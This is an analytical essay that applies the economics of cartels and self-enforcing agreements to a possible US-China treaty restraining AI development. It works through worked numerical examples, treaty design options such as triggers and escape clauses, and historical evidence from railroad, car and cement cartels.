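# Loosening the terms of an AI restraint agreement when the temptation to cheat is highest

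## Why agreements without an enforcer are weakest when cheating pays most

Parties keep a self-enforcing agreement only because they would lose more than they would gain by breaking it. No court or other outside power penalizes a breach. Price-fixing cartels have to work this way because judges will not uphold their contracts, and so do arms treaties between great powers. An agreement between the United States and China to hold back the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would also have to be self-enforcing.

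Agreements without an enforcer are weak when events sharply raise the reward for cheating, because their terms usually stay fixed. One remedy is to agree in advance that each party can hold back less in periods when cheating pays most. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) derived this remedy for cartels facing a surge in demand. It is contentious for AI because cheating may pay most when holding back matters most.

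### The test

The logic comes down to one comparison, which Telser (1980) set out in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*. A party stops cooperating if, and only if, what it gains now by stopping exceeds the expected present value of carrying on. The gain now is the temptation: what a party gets at once by defecting, that is, by breaking the agreement openly or in secret, while the others still keep it. Against it stands the value of the future, the benefit that the party expects from keeping the agreement alive and loses by defecting. Later benefits count for less than early ones. A discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a party values the next period relative to this one. If the agreement is worth b per period, the value of the future is

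V = δb + δ²b + δ³b + … = δb / (1 − δ).

The agreement holds while the temptation is no larger than V, and it has to pass that test for every party in every period.

A fixed rule can work for years and then fail. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 a year to each of two parties and δ is 0.9, which makes the value of the future 90. In an ordinary year, a party could gain 50 by cheating, so it complies. If cheating would bring 120 in a later year, the agreement fails, even though both parties are as patient as before and the future is still worth 90. The working-paper version of the cartel model, Rotemberg and Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), traces the problem to a mismatch between the punishment, which depends on the demand firms expect in later periods, and the reward for cheating, which depends on the demand they can see today.

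A rigid limit, which stays the same however large the temptation becomes, can undermine an agreement before an exceptional year arrives. Suppose exceptional years occur at random, on average one year in ten, and everyone expects the first one to end the agreement permanently. The value of the future in an ordinary year is then about 43 instead of 90. That is less than the ordinary temptation of 50, so the agreement never starts.

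Suppose the parties agree that in an exceptional year each may openly do part of what the limit normally forbids. This halves the agreement's benefit for that year, to 5, but it also lowers the gain from cheating, say from 120 to 80. The average benefit falls to 9.5 and the value of the future to 85.5, which still exceeds the gain from cheating in both kinds of year. If exceptional years come every other year, though, the average benefit is 7.5, the value of the future is 67.5, and the agreement fails again. Loosening reduces the future benefits that give the parties a reason to comply, so it works only if it is rare or small.

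### What an AI agreement could restrain

No treaty limiting AI development was in force in early December 2026. The closest things to one were the US-China dialogue that Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* and the understanding that Udinmwen (2026) described in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Training compute, the computing power used to train a model, is the most concrete thing to restrain. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a compute cap, which is an upper limit on training compute. A cap is attractive largely because data centres are large and inspectors can count chips. Finke points out that a cap slows progress without stopping it, since better data and algorithms get more out of the same computing power.

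That gap is one reason to restrain the research as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI development. The most sensitive part is automated AI research, in which AI systems design and test their successors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which AI systems replace humans in significant parts of AI research in the late 2020s. It considers restraints ranging from a mild limit on the size of new training runs to a complete stop. Automated research is probably harder to monitor than a big training run, because it can run on the same chips that serve ordinary customers.

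An agreement could also limit the release of finished models by restricting who may use them and for what. On its own, this would do little to stop a state from training a stronger model and keeping it for its own laboratories and armed forces.

Signatories would have fairly weak reasons to comply. Finke assumes that no signatory can switch off another's data centres, so the main reason to comply is that a violation would damage the violator's reputation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a game-theoretic model of a US-China pause, includes more tangible benefits, which are a lower risk of catastrophe and the money both sides save by not racing.

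The temptation to cheat could become too strong for these supports near a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which the risks, or the advantage of being first, rise sharply. Progress may also speed up there. Gan's model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With Gan's illustrative inputs, this takes 18 months at full speed, with the first half of the progress taking about 15 months and the second half about 3. So a month of cheating late in the period yields far more progress than a month early on.

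Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and states are more willing to race when they are sure that superintelligence is possible, when they are nearly level, and when the winner's advantage is large. A visible breakthrough would remove doubt that superintelligence is possible. The United States and China may also be nearly level, since Finke puts the American lead at around seven months.

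Gradual change can damage an agreement as much as sudden change. Gan supposes that two countries pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. The capability gap between them stays the same, but the later the follower starts a secret programme, the faster it would close the gap. It would need 12 months if it started at the outset, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. A rule that inspectors must find cheating within a year is therefore good enough at first. But if the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, within the limit, it will already have overtaken the leader.

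In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of detecting cheating in time is enough to deter it. But the window for detection keeps shrinking, so maintaining that chance takes more and more monitoring. After month 18.9, the monitoring costs each country more than it gains from the pause. That date depends on assumed payoffs (halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8), but the window shrinks for as long as computing power grows.

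### Five ways to loosen, and one way to leave

Negotiators who expect such trouble can provide for it in at least five ways.

1. *A higher limit on a trigger.* The agreement names an event or a measurement, and when it occurs the limit rises to a level that the parties chose in advance. Finke calls a condition that raises a compute cap a relaxation condition.
2. *An escape clause.* One party suspends an obligation for a time without violating the agreement or leaving it. In the trade agreements that Rosendorff and Milner (2001) model in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, that party pays a penalty, its partners do not retaliate, and in the next period it returns to full compliance with its reputation intact.
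3. *A limit that rises by date.* The calendar decides, so nobody can argue over whether a trigger has occurred. Gan's suggestion of an earlier scheduled restart belongs here.
4. *A renegotiated limit.* The parties fix an occasion to reopen the terms and leave the new terms open. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, models states that are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains and renegotiate as experience tells them.
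5. *A shared advance.* The parties take a step forward in AI capability together, under agreed conditions, so that none gains it alone. A single international development project, which Finke discusses as one route out of a compute cap, would be the fullest version.

Which of these helps depends on how predictable the temptation is. A limit that rises by date suits a gradual change that everyone can foresee, like the growth of computing power in Gan's model, but is useless against a surprise. A trigger can handle an event whose timing is a surprise, provided the negotiators anticipated that kind of event. Renegotiation can handle one that nobody anticipated, but the talks would then take place while at least one party has a strong reason to cheat, and that party would bargain accordingly.

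Escape clauses transfer least well to AI because a country that suspends a compute cap for three months keeps the model it trained, whereas a country that raises a tariff for three years can lower it again. A shared advance avoids that problem by removing the lead that makes cheating attractive. But it needs far more trust and organization than the other options, and Finke thinks a global project might require an unprecedented level of coordination.

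Triggers for raising a limit also differ in whether they respond to a fall in danger or a rise in the temptation to cheat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests lifting its restrictions under conditions that concern danger, including a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and strong controls on misuse. The cartel result concerns temptation. A treaty with only danger-based conditions would not loosen its limits when a rival's breakthrough made cheating more tempting.

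A state that withdraws from a treaty ends its obligations and its status as a party, as Helfer explains in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, and if the treaty has only two parties, it ends for both. Loosening the terms keeps some restraint in place, along with the threat of losing it, while withdrawal from a two-party treaty leaves neither. In a sample of 142 treaties that Helfer cites, 60 percent had an exit clause, though fewer than half of the security agreements did.

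### What each side of the choice risks

Much of the case for loosening rests on the risk that a rigid limit will break and preserve no restraint at all, even though a rigid limit that holds preserves more than a loosened one. Helfer adds that flexible terms can bring in states that would otherwise refuse to sign, and let them adjust their commitments instead of violating them when compliance becomes too burdensome.

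Rosendorff and Milner find that if the penalty for using an escape clause is too high, countries hit by a severe shock abandon the agreement, and if it is too low, they use the clause so often that the agreement produces little cooperation.

The case against loosening is stronger for AI than for cartels. A cartel that loosens its terms in a boom gives up some profit and can tighten them again. An AI agreement that loosens when the temptation to cheat is high may be loosening when the danger is high too. In Gan's calibration, an assumed three quarters of the catastrophe risk from an unrestrained race falls in the last three months before AI surpasses human scientists, when progress is also fastest. The worry that danger and temptation peak together is a common one. In addition, Finke expects organisations with money at stake in frontier AI to put substantial effort into meeting a relaxation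 condition, whatever its purpose.

Besides loosening the terms, the parties can repair a failing test by detecting cheating faster, which shrinks what a cheater can gain before the others respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of compliance checks built into AI chips, notes that if verification is close to real time, a defector would have to complete any decisive move very quickly, perhaps within hours. The parties can also make the agreement worth more. In Gan's example, committing both countries to the same safety research during the pause moves the last supportable date from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

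Fear of catastrophe may help deter cheating even without a clause designed to do so. In the same study of AI chips, whether a state defects depends on whether better odds of winning outweigh the added risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues conclude that once states consider losing control of a superintelligence bad enough, pausing is in each state's own interest, whatever the other does. If that fear grows as quickly as the prize when a threshold comes near, a rigid limit could survive the period when it would otherwise be most likely to break. It probably will not survive if governments see the prize much more clearly than the danger.

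## The cartel model in which the best agreement asks for less in a boom

Rotemberg and Saloner model a cartel of N firms that make the same product at the same constant cost per unit. Customers buy from whichever firm is cheapest. The firms would earn the most as a group by charging the monopoly price, the price a single owner of all N firms would choose, but they cannot sign a contract to charge it.

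In each period, the firms see how strong demand is, set their prices at the same time, and then learn what the others charged. Demand is drawn at random each period, independently of the past, so a boom today doesn't change the chance of a boom tomorrow. If any firm ever undercuts the agreed price, all of them sell at cost from the next period on, and none earns a profit again. The threat is credible because a firm whose rivals all sell at cost cannot gain by charging any other price.

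### Why the agreed price has to fall

Let π be the profit that each of the N firms earns in a period at the agreed price. A firm that charges slightly less takes every customer, so it collects almost all of the group's profit, Nπ, instead of π. The temptation to cheat is therefore about (N − 1)π, and it grows with demand.

The value of the future has the same form as before, with a firm's average profit in place of a fixed benefit:

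V = δ / (1 − δ) × (the average of π over all levels of demand).

Today's demand does not appear in this formula, so a cheater loses as much by cheating in a slump as in a boom. The agreement holds in a given period if

(N − 1)π ≤ V.

This puts a ceiling of V / (N − 1) on each firm's profit in any period, however strong demand is. In a slump, each firm's share of the monopoly profit is below the ceiling, so the cartel can charge the monopoly price. That share rises with demand and reaches the ceiling at some cutoff level. If the firms charged the monopoly price when demand was above that cutoff, each would gain more by cheating than it would lose.

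Above the cutoff, the cartel does best by keeping profit exactly at the ceiling. A stronger boom brings more customers at any given price, so the cartel must lower the agreed price as demand rises, and the price can end up lower than in a slump.

V and the ceiling depend on each other. When the firms give up some profit in booms, the future is worth less, which lowers the ceiling and forces them to give up a little more. Rotemberg and Saloner state two conditions under which V and the ceiling settle at consistent values, with a cutoff somewhere in the range of demand. First, N has to be smaller than 1 / (1 − δ). With more firms than that, each firm's share of the future is too small to deter cheating even in the worst slump. Second, demand has to vary enough that profits in the best periods are well above average. If it varies less, the monopoly price holds in every period. When both conditions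 hold, adding firms or making them less patient lowers the cutoff.

Nobody cheats in this model, so the punishment never takes place. Rotemberg and Saloner call the low prices in a boom "price wars", but the firms agreed on those prices and, as Knittel and Lepore (2006) point out in *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, do not go back to competing.

Rotemberg and Saloner also consider a cartel that can charge only the monopoly price or a price equal to cost. When demand is above the cutoff, its members know that the monopoly price cannot hold, so they expect competition and compete. The price drops straight to cost instead of declining gradually. Because the cartel makes no profit in strong booms, its future is worth less, which lowers the cutoff. It therefore also fails at some fairly ordinary levels of demand at which a flexible cartel could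 still have charged the full monopoly price. Rotemberg and Saloner concede that the all-or-nothing agreement is simpler and less delicate, since the firms do not have to work out a separate price for every level of demand.

### A cartel in numbers

Nilssen's *Dynamic oligopoly theory* sets out a version with two firms and two equally likely levels of demand. Suppose the industry can earn 100 in a slump and 200 in a boom, and the discount factor is 0.55.

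With the monopoly price in both states, each firm earns 50 in a slump and 100 in a boom, or 75 on average. The present value of its future profits is 0.55 / 0.45 × 75, or about 91.7. A firm that cheats in a slump gains 50, which is less than 91.7, so the agreement holds. In a boom, a cheater takes all 200 instead of 100, and the agreement fails because this gain of 100 is more than 91.7.

Lowering each firm's boom profit to 91.7 is not enough to prevent cheating, because it also lowers the average profit to 70.8 and the value of the future to 86.6. Repeating the correction brings boom profit down to 78.6. The average is then 64.3, and the value of the future is 78.6, which equals what a cheater gains in a boom. The firms give up about a fifth of their boom profit and keep all of their profit at other times.

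An all-or-nothing cartel with the same numbers earns nothing in booms. Its members therefore expect an average of only 25 per period, which makes their future profits worth 30.6. Cheating in a slump gains 50, which is more than that, so the agreement collapses in slumps too, even though the original problem was only in booms.

Flexibility makes a difference only when the firms' patience falls within a limited range. By Nilssen's formula, each firm in this example can keep the following boom profit.

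| Discount factor | Profit per firm in a slump | Profit per firm in a boom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.571 or more | 50 | 100 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 78.6 |
| 0.52 | 50 | 59.1 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| below 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

When the discount factor is above 0.571, the firms are patient enough to charge the monopoly price all the time. Below 0.50, no agreement works, however flexible. Ellison's *Dynamic Competition* derives the same pattern for N firms, where collusion is impossible if the discount factor is below 1 − 1/N. When it equals 1 − 1/N, the firms earn the same profit in booms and slumps, so the boom price has to be lower than the slump price.

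The discount factor depends both on how patient the firms are and on how long a cheater can go on before the others respond. Nilssen shows that if two firms meet half as often, the discount factor they need in order to collude at all, measured over the original period, rises from 0.50 to 0.71. Slow detection has a similar effect, so a cartel that takes too long to notice a price cut may be unable to save itself by lowering its boom price.

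Loosening works well in this cartel because the temptation shrinks in exact proportion to the profit that the firms agree on. Rotemberg and Saloner also consider more complicated cases. If unit costs rise with output, a cheater may not want to serve the whole market. In their numerical example, the agreed price rises with demand and then falls. It rises again in the strongest booms because a cheater would no longer expand enough to exploit the extra demand. If firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, higher demand does not have to raise the temptation, and Rotemberg and Saloner construct a case in which higher demand lowers it.

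In another example where firms choose output, the agreed price keeps rising through the boom but falls further behind the monopoly price. The general result therefore concerns restraint relative to the level that would be best for the group. It applies when the temptation to cheat is high relative to the value of future cooperation, which is often but not always true in a boom.

### Two AI powers near a threshold

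The same arithmetic applies to two states that have agreed to hold back AI development. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has estimated the real ones.

Full restraint by both states is worth 1 per period to each of them. In an ordinary period, a state gains 2 by cheating. In one period out of five, at random, a capability threshold is near and a cheater gains 8. The discount factor is 0.8, which makes a benefit of 1 in every later period worth 4 today. If either state cheats, the agreement collapses and both get 0 in every later period. The benefit of restraint and the gain from cheating are both proportional to the restraint required, so at half restraint, a period near a threshold is worth 0.5 to each state and a cheater gains 4.

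Requiring full restraint at all times passes the test in ordinary periods, when a party would gain 2 by cheating and lose future cooperation worth 4. It fails near a threshold, because the gain from cheating rises to 8 while the value of future cooperation stays at 4.

Let r be the fraction of full restraint that the agreement requires near thresholds, while full restraint still applies the rest of the time. The value of the future is 4 × (0.8 + 0.2r), and a cheater near a threshold gains 8r. The two are equal when r is about 0.44. Near thresholds, each state may then openly do a little more than half of what the agreement otherwise forbids, and neither can gain by doing more.

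If the negotiators insist on full restraint anyway, the agreement fails at once, like the earlier one that everyone expected to end in the first exceptional year. Nobody benefits from the first threshold onwards, so the value of the future in an ordinary period is only 1.78, which is less than the gain of 2 from cheating.

A cruder alternative is to suspend all restraint near thresholds and return to full restraint afterwards. The future is then worth 3.2, which is enough to deter cheating in ordinary periods. The all-or-nothing cartel did worse because its booms were much more common than thresholds are here. On average, suspension preserves benefits of 0.8 per period and planned loosening preserves 0.89, so most of the improvement over a rigid limit comes from having any rule for thresholds that the parties will follow. But the remaining difference arises entirely near thresholds, where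 restraint may do the most good. The calculation also assumes that the states can return to where they were, which is doubtful if they train better models during the suspension.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Restraint that holds near a threshold |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.44 |
| Cheating near a threshold gains 80 | 0.04 |
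| A shared advance cuts the gain from 8 to 4 | 1, on everything outside the shared advance |
| Both states value restraint near thresholds at 10 | 1 |
| The discount factor is 0.9 | 1 |
| The states restore the agreement five periods after a collapse | 0.29 |
| Half of the gain of 8 remains however far the limit loosens | 0 |

With a gain of 80, planned loosening effectively suspends the agreement, though the agreement still has some value because it holds in ordinary periods. But if an AI breakthrough would bring overwhelming power, even a clever schedule of limits is unlikely to preserve much restraint just before it.

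A shared advance changes the other side of the comparison, the gain from cheating. Suppose the two states take part of the step together, so that a cheater could win only 4 by going further alone, and restraint on everything else is still worth 1 per period. The gain from cheating then equals the value of the future, so full restraint on the rest just holds. Halving the temptation therefore allows more than twice as much restraint as before. If the shared step brought new dangers, the period would be worth less than 1 and full restraint on the rest would no longer hold.

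The best argument for a rigid limit is the case in which both states value restraint near thresholds at 10. Because cheating would forfeit restraint at later thresholds, the future is worth 11.2, which exceeds the gain of 8 from cheating, so no loosening is needed. Any value of at least 6 would be enough. But the states' beliefs about the danger matter as much as the danger itself, because both must value restraint this highly. If one still values restraint near thresholds at 1, its future is worth only 4, so it cheats.

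More patience also removes the need for loosening. In this example, planned loosening helps only when the discount factor is between about 0.70 and 0.89, because full restraint holds above that range and no restraint holds below it.

Permanent collapse is a strong assumption. Rotemberg and Saloner admit that infinitely long punishments are not compelling when an industry's members change over time, and governments change too. If both states expect to rebuild the agreement after five periods, a cheater has less to lose, and the level of restraint that holds near a threshold drops to 0.29. An easy path back into the agreement may be desirable after an accident or a misunderstanding, but it weakens deterrence.

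The last row of the table is the most worrying for using the cartel result. Suppose that 4 of the 8 comes from getting somewhere first, and that a cheater would win that 4 even if the agreement required very little. At any positive level of restraint, a cheater then gains more than 4, while the future is worth less than 4 unless restraint is full. No partial limit can hold, so the states can only suspend the agreement near thresholds. A cartel does not face this problem because a firm that undercuts the agreed price always gains in proportion to the agreed profit. Whether the gain from cheating on an AI agreement falls smoothly as the limit loosens probably depends on what the limit covers. An agreement on the amount of training compute looks closer to the cartel, while a ban on one decisive experiment looks more like the last row.

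### When the future is getting worse

The model assumes that the temptation to cheat in one period doesn't help predict the temptation in the next. Real booms tend to last for a while and then fade, and a state near an AI breakthrough would be unlikely to expect next year's temptation to be independent of this year's.

Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, replace random draws of demand with a regular cycle that every firm can foresee. A cheater still gains most at the top of the boom, but it loses least when demand is about to fall, because the price war then destroys profits that would have been poor anyway. They find that firms have the most trouble colluding when demand is falling, and that the agreed price is lower then than at the same level of demand when it is rising.

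The cartel from the earlier example illustrates this, with two firms, a discount factor of 0.55 and a four-period cycle. Suppose the industry can earn 100, 190, 200 and 190 in the four periods of each cycle. If the firms always charge the monopoly price, each firm compares the following amounts.

| Phase | Industry profit | Gain from cheating | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 100 | 50 | 113.2 |
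| Rising | 190 | 95 | 110.9 |
| Peak | 200 | 100 | 101.6 |
| Falling | 190 | 95 | 89.8 |

The agreement holds at the peak, where the temptation to cheat is largest, but fails one period later. For the same level of demand, the gain from cheating is the same whether demand is rising or falling. When demand is falling, however, the bottom of the cycle lies ahead instead of the peak, so a cheater has less to lose. Nilssen also finds that the agreement is hardest to sustain at the start of the downturn. The effect is strong because firms discount the distant future, so the next period or two make up most of what a cheater stands to lose.

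This seems to contradict Rotemberg and Saloner, who find that collusion is harder to sustain in booms. Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, resolves most of the conflict by clarifying what they mean by a boom. In their model, demand is drawn independently each period, so an unusually good period is likely to be followed by a worse one, and firms in a boom expect demand to fall. In both models, cooperation is harder to sustain when current demand is high relative to expected future demand.

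Real demand lies somewhere between independent draws and a perfectly regular cycle. Kandori (1991), in *Correlated Demand Shocks and Price Wars During Booms*, allows a boom to make another boom more likely. The agreed price still falls when demand rises, as in the original model, if the discount factor and the number of firms stand in a certain relation. Bernhardt and Rastad (2014), in *Country Cartels*, explain that the result can survive because the temptation to cheat responds more strongly to current conditions than the value of future cooperation does, even though a boom that may persist raises both.

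Bagwell and Staiger (1997), in *Collusion Over the Business Cycle*, let demand switch at random between phases of fast and slow growth. If fast growth today makes fast growth tomorrow more likely, the highest prices the cartel can sustain are at least as high in the fast phase as in the slow one. If fast growth tends to give way to slow growth, the pattern reverses. They also find that the price cycle is more pronounced when firms expect booms to be short and recessions to be long. They treat Rotemberg and Saloner's result as a special case that applies to temporary shocks. The cartel has to lower its agreed price when demand jumps briefly, but not at the start of a long expansion.

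Long danger periods could make a rigid limit in an AI agreement easier to keep if the parties recognise the danger, and harder if they do not. Suppose that in the example of the two states, thresholds still take up a fifth of all periods but come in runs, so that a period near a threshold leads to another with probability 0.6. If both states value restraint at 1 in every period, the restraint that holds near thresholds falls from 0.44 to 0.40, because they now expect several loosened periods in a row. But if they value restraint more near thresholds, they lose more if the agreement collapses during a run. Both would then need to value restraint near thresholds at only 4, instead of 6, for a full limit to hold throughout.

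Firms' ability to punish cheating can also change over the cycle. In Fabra's model, when production capacity is tight, firms have no spare output in a boom with which to flood the market and punish a cheater. Cheaters then have less to fear, so collusion is again hardest to sustain in booms. When capacity is ample, Haltiwanger and Harrington's finding still holds. Knittel and Lepore let firms choose their capacity and find that the result depends on its cost. If capacity is expensive enough, firms hold little of it, and at equal levels of demand their prices are generally lower when demand is growing than when it is shrinking.

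Computing power may play a similar role in an AI agreement. If a state has no spare chips with which to catch up after its rival cheats, its threat to resume the race is weak, at least for a while. Leaving both sides with substantial idle capacity would strengthen the threat, but it would also let a cheater cheat on a larger scale. Fabra's model contains the same tension, since limits on capacity reduce both what a cheater can gain and how strongly the others can retaliate.

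Bernhardt and Rastad consider a cartel whose members are countries. Each government cares about what the income does for its citizens, so an extra dollar matters more in bad times. It also has fixed costs to cover whatever the state of the market. If governments are risk-averse enough, but not too risk-averse, cooperation is hard both when demand is very high, because there is a lot to gain by cheating, and when it is very low, because governments are desperate for a little more income. If either the fixed costs or the risk aversion is removed, the original result returns. A trigger that responds only to the size of the prize would miss a state that cheats out of desperation, for example because it is falling far behind in AI and believes it cannot let that happen.

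### A breakthrough that ends the game

Nilssen considers the extreme case of a worsening future, in which two firms know which period will be their last, and shows that they cannot collude at all. In the last period, neither firm can threaten to punish the other later, so both sell at cost. In the period before that, both know that the last one will be competitive whatever they do, so they again have nothing to lose by undercutting each other, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Collusion requires that the firms never be certain that a given period is the last.

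An AI threshold could be the last period of a relationship between two states if the first to cross it gains a permanent and overwhelming advantage, or if crossing it leads to a catastrophe that neither survives. Nobody knows when that period will come, so the agreement does not have to unravel in quite the way Nilssen describes. But once they reached a threshold, each state would know that there might be no later period in which to punish a cheater or reward a partner.

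In the example with a gain of 8, suppose that each threshold ends the relationship with probability 0.5, whether or not anybody cheats. The restraint that the agreement can sustain near thresholds then drops from 0.44 to 0.15. The agreement still holds in ordinary periods, because the future is worth about 2.37 there and the gain from cheating is 2. If the probability rises above roughly 0.78, the agreement fails in ordinary periods as well.

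If every threshold is certain to end the relationship, a cheater near a threshold loses nothing later, so no positive level of restraint holds. In ordinary periods the future is worth 1.78, less than the gain of 2 from cheating. The figure is the same for the rigid limit that everyone expects to break, because in both cases the benefits stop at the first threshold. Lowering the limit in ordinary periods does not make the agreement hold, since it reduces the gain from cheating and the value of the future by the same proportion.

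It would help a little if the final threshold were less likely to arrive. If the chance in any given period were below one in six, instead of one in five, the states could keep full restraint until it came. The agreement would then collapse completely, but the delay might still be quite valuable if the parties used it to make the breakthrough safer.

Valuing restraint more highly helps much less when a threshold may end the relationship. When both states valued restraint near thresholds at 10 and thresholds never ended the relationship, a full limit held easily. If each threshold has a 0.5 chance of being the last, the same valuation supports restraint of only 0.22, and if the threshold is certain to be the last, it supports none. A high valuation works by making states afraid to lose restraint at later thresholds, so it has less effect when later thresholds are less likely.

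A smaller gain from cheating now can still deter a cheater at a final threshold. The fear of catastrophe that leads states to pause in the model by Roussel and colleagues might reduce that gain. If the fear is strong enough, the gain of 8 may fall to zero or below, and a state then holds back without any promise about the future.

A shared advance is another possibility, but it has to reduce the gain from breaking away much further than before. When thresholds did not end the relationship, cutting that gain from 8 to 4 was enough for full restraint on the rest. If there is a 0.5 chance that the threshold is final, the gain has to fall to about 1.4, and if the threshold is certain to be final, it has to fall to zero. The parties would need to arrange the shared step so that neither could get anything worth having by breaking away, which in practice probably means joint control over the computing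 power and the models.

The cartel result therefore gives good support for planned loosening if AI progress brings a series of important breakthroughs that each leave both sides with something to lose, but very little if the states expect one breakthrough to settle everything. The states may also disagree about which case applies. A state that privately thinks the next breakthrough will be decisive will treat the agreement as nearly worthless, even while its partner is still weighing what both could gain over the next twenty years.

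## What real cartels did when demand rose

Several cartels have charged less when demand was high, as Rotemberg and Saloner's model predicts. It is harder to tell whether their members agreed to lower prices or stopped cooperating, because price records look much the same either way.

### Railroads, cars and cement

The Joint Executive Committee was a legal cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s. Shipping grain across the Great Lakes was cheaper, but ice closed that route for months at a time, so a late thaw sent more business to the railroads. Rotemberg and Saloner took an existing index of how far the railroads departed from their agreed rates and compared it with rail traffic and with two likely causes of high demand, long lake closures and large harvests.

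| Year | Departure from agreed rates | Share of wheat sent by rail | Days lakes closed, April to December | US grain harvest (1885 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0.00 | 22% | 35 | 90 |
| 1881 | 0.44 | 50% | 69 | 68 |
| 1882 | 0.21 | 14% | 35 | 90 |
| 1883 | 0.00 | 27% | 58 | 87 |
| 1884 | 0.40 | 34% | 58 | 99 |
| 1885 | 0.67 | 48.5% | 61 | 100 |
| 1886 | 0.06 | 17% | 50 | 94 |

The railroads departed furthest from their agreed rates in 1881, 1884 and 1885, when they also carried the most grain. This is weak evidence that high demand caused the price cuts, because cutting prices also attracts traffic. The lake closures are better evidence because the railroads had no influence over the ice, and the lakes stayed closed longest in 1881 and 1885. They were closed for equally long in 1883 and 1884, but only 1884 had a price war. Rotemberg and Saloner attribute this difference to the poor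 harvest of 1883. But the 1881 harvest was by far the smallest of the seven years, so by the same reasoning there should have been no price war that year.

The evidence on cars comes from a 1981 study by the economist Timothy Bresnahan. American car production rose 45 percent in 1955 and fell 44 percent the next year. The economy shrank by 1 percent in 1954, grew by 7 percent in 1955, and grew by only 2 percent in 1956. Bresnahan found that a model of competing firms fitted the prices of 1955, while a model of colluding firms fitted those of 1954 and 1956. This pattern matches the all-or-nothing version of the cartel model. But it covers only one boom, and a price war that broke out for some other reason would also have raised sales.

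In annual US data from 1947 to 1981, Rotemberg and Saloner found that the price of cement fell by 0.4 to 0.9 percent relative to other prices for each extra percentage point of economic growth. The relative price rose in the recession years of 1954 and 1958, and fell in 1955 and 1959. They examined cement because another economist had singled it out as an industry whose cartels broke up in recessions, the opposite of the pattern they found.

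They do not regard the cement results as conclusive, partly because economic growth may be a proxy for a variable they left out. Cement makers could also just have been slow to change their prices, which would make cement relatively cheap whenever a boom pushed other prices up. The effect is roughly twice as large when cement prices are compared with those of other construction materials as when they are compared with producer prices in general, which fits this explanation if construction material prices rise fastest in a boom.

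### A rival explanation for price wars

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in which cheating is hard to see. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not its rivals' output or the strength of demand. A low price could mean that a rival has overproduced, or only that demand is weak.

The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, every firm expands its output to what it would choose without an agreement, keeps it there for a fixed time, and then returns to the agreed level. A firm that secretly overproduces earns more now but makes such a price war more likely. The cartel sets its terms so that the extra risk cancels out the extra gain.

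No firm cheats in this model, so weak demand causes every price war, and all the firms know it. They still cut their prices, because if a low price went unpunished, firms could cheat safely.

In both theories, low prices are part of a working agreement. Perfect monitoring would end the price wars in Green and Porter's model, but the firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's model already observe everything and still have to charge less in a boom.

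The railroads have been the main test case. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether they switched between colluding and competing, and they apparently did. According to Ellison's lecture summary of the results, price wars took up about 28 percent of the weeks, and the average rate was about 16 cents per 100 pounds in those weeks and 28 cents in the others. But Rotemberg and Saloner point out that Porter found no sign of price wars starting when demand was unexpectedly low.

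Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tested both theories on the same railroads and found some support for Green and Porter's. The cartel's manager, Albert Fink, hired people to count the railcars leaving Chicago, so the railroads knew how much grain each of them carried. They could not see a discount that one of them had secretly given a grain shipper, but it would show up as a surge in traffic. Unusually high demand was therefore suspicious, and price wars were somewhat more likely after an unexplained surge in total traffic, and also after one railroad had carried an unusually large share.

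Ellison acknowledges that this evidence is weak. The data contain only 8 to 11 price wars, and the effects are barely significant. They are also too small to have deterred anyone, since a railroad that cheated could have gained perhaps 10 percent in market share while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percent. Ellison also found suggestive signs that some railroads gave secret discounts. If so, part of what happened was cheating, which occurs in neither model.

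The railroad cartel also seems to have switched between collusion and price wars rather than loosening gradually. By Ellison's estimates, a price war had about a 93 percent chance of continuing into the next week, so the average one lasted around 14 weeks. Outside the price wars, rates were close to the monopoly level.

An AI agreement could have Green and Porter's problem if inspectors can count chips but cannot follow research. A sudden improvement in one country's models might come from a permitted discovery or from a secret training run, and the other country might feel it had to respond either way. A trigger that raised the limit after a breakthrough would not help much if nobody could tell whether the breakthrough was legitimate.

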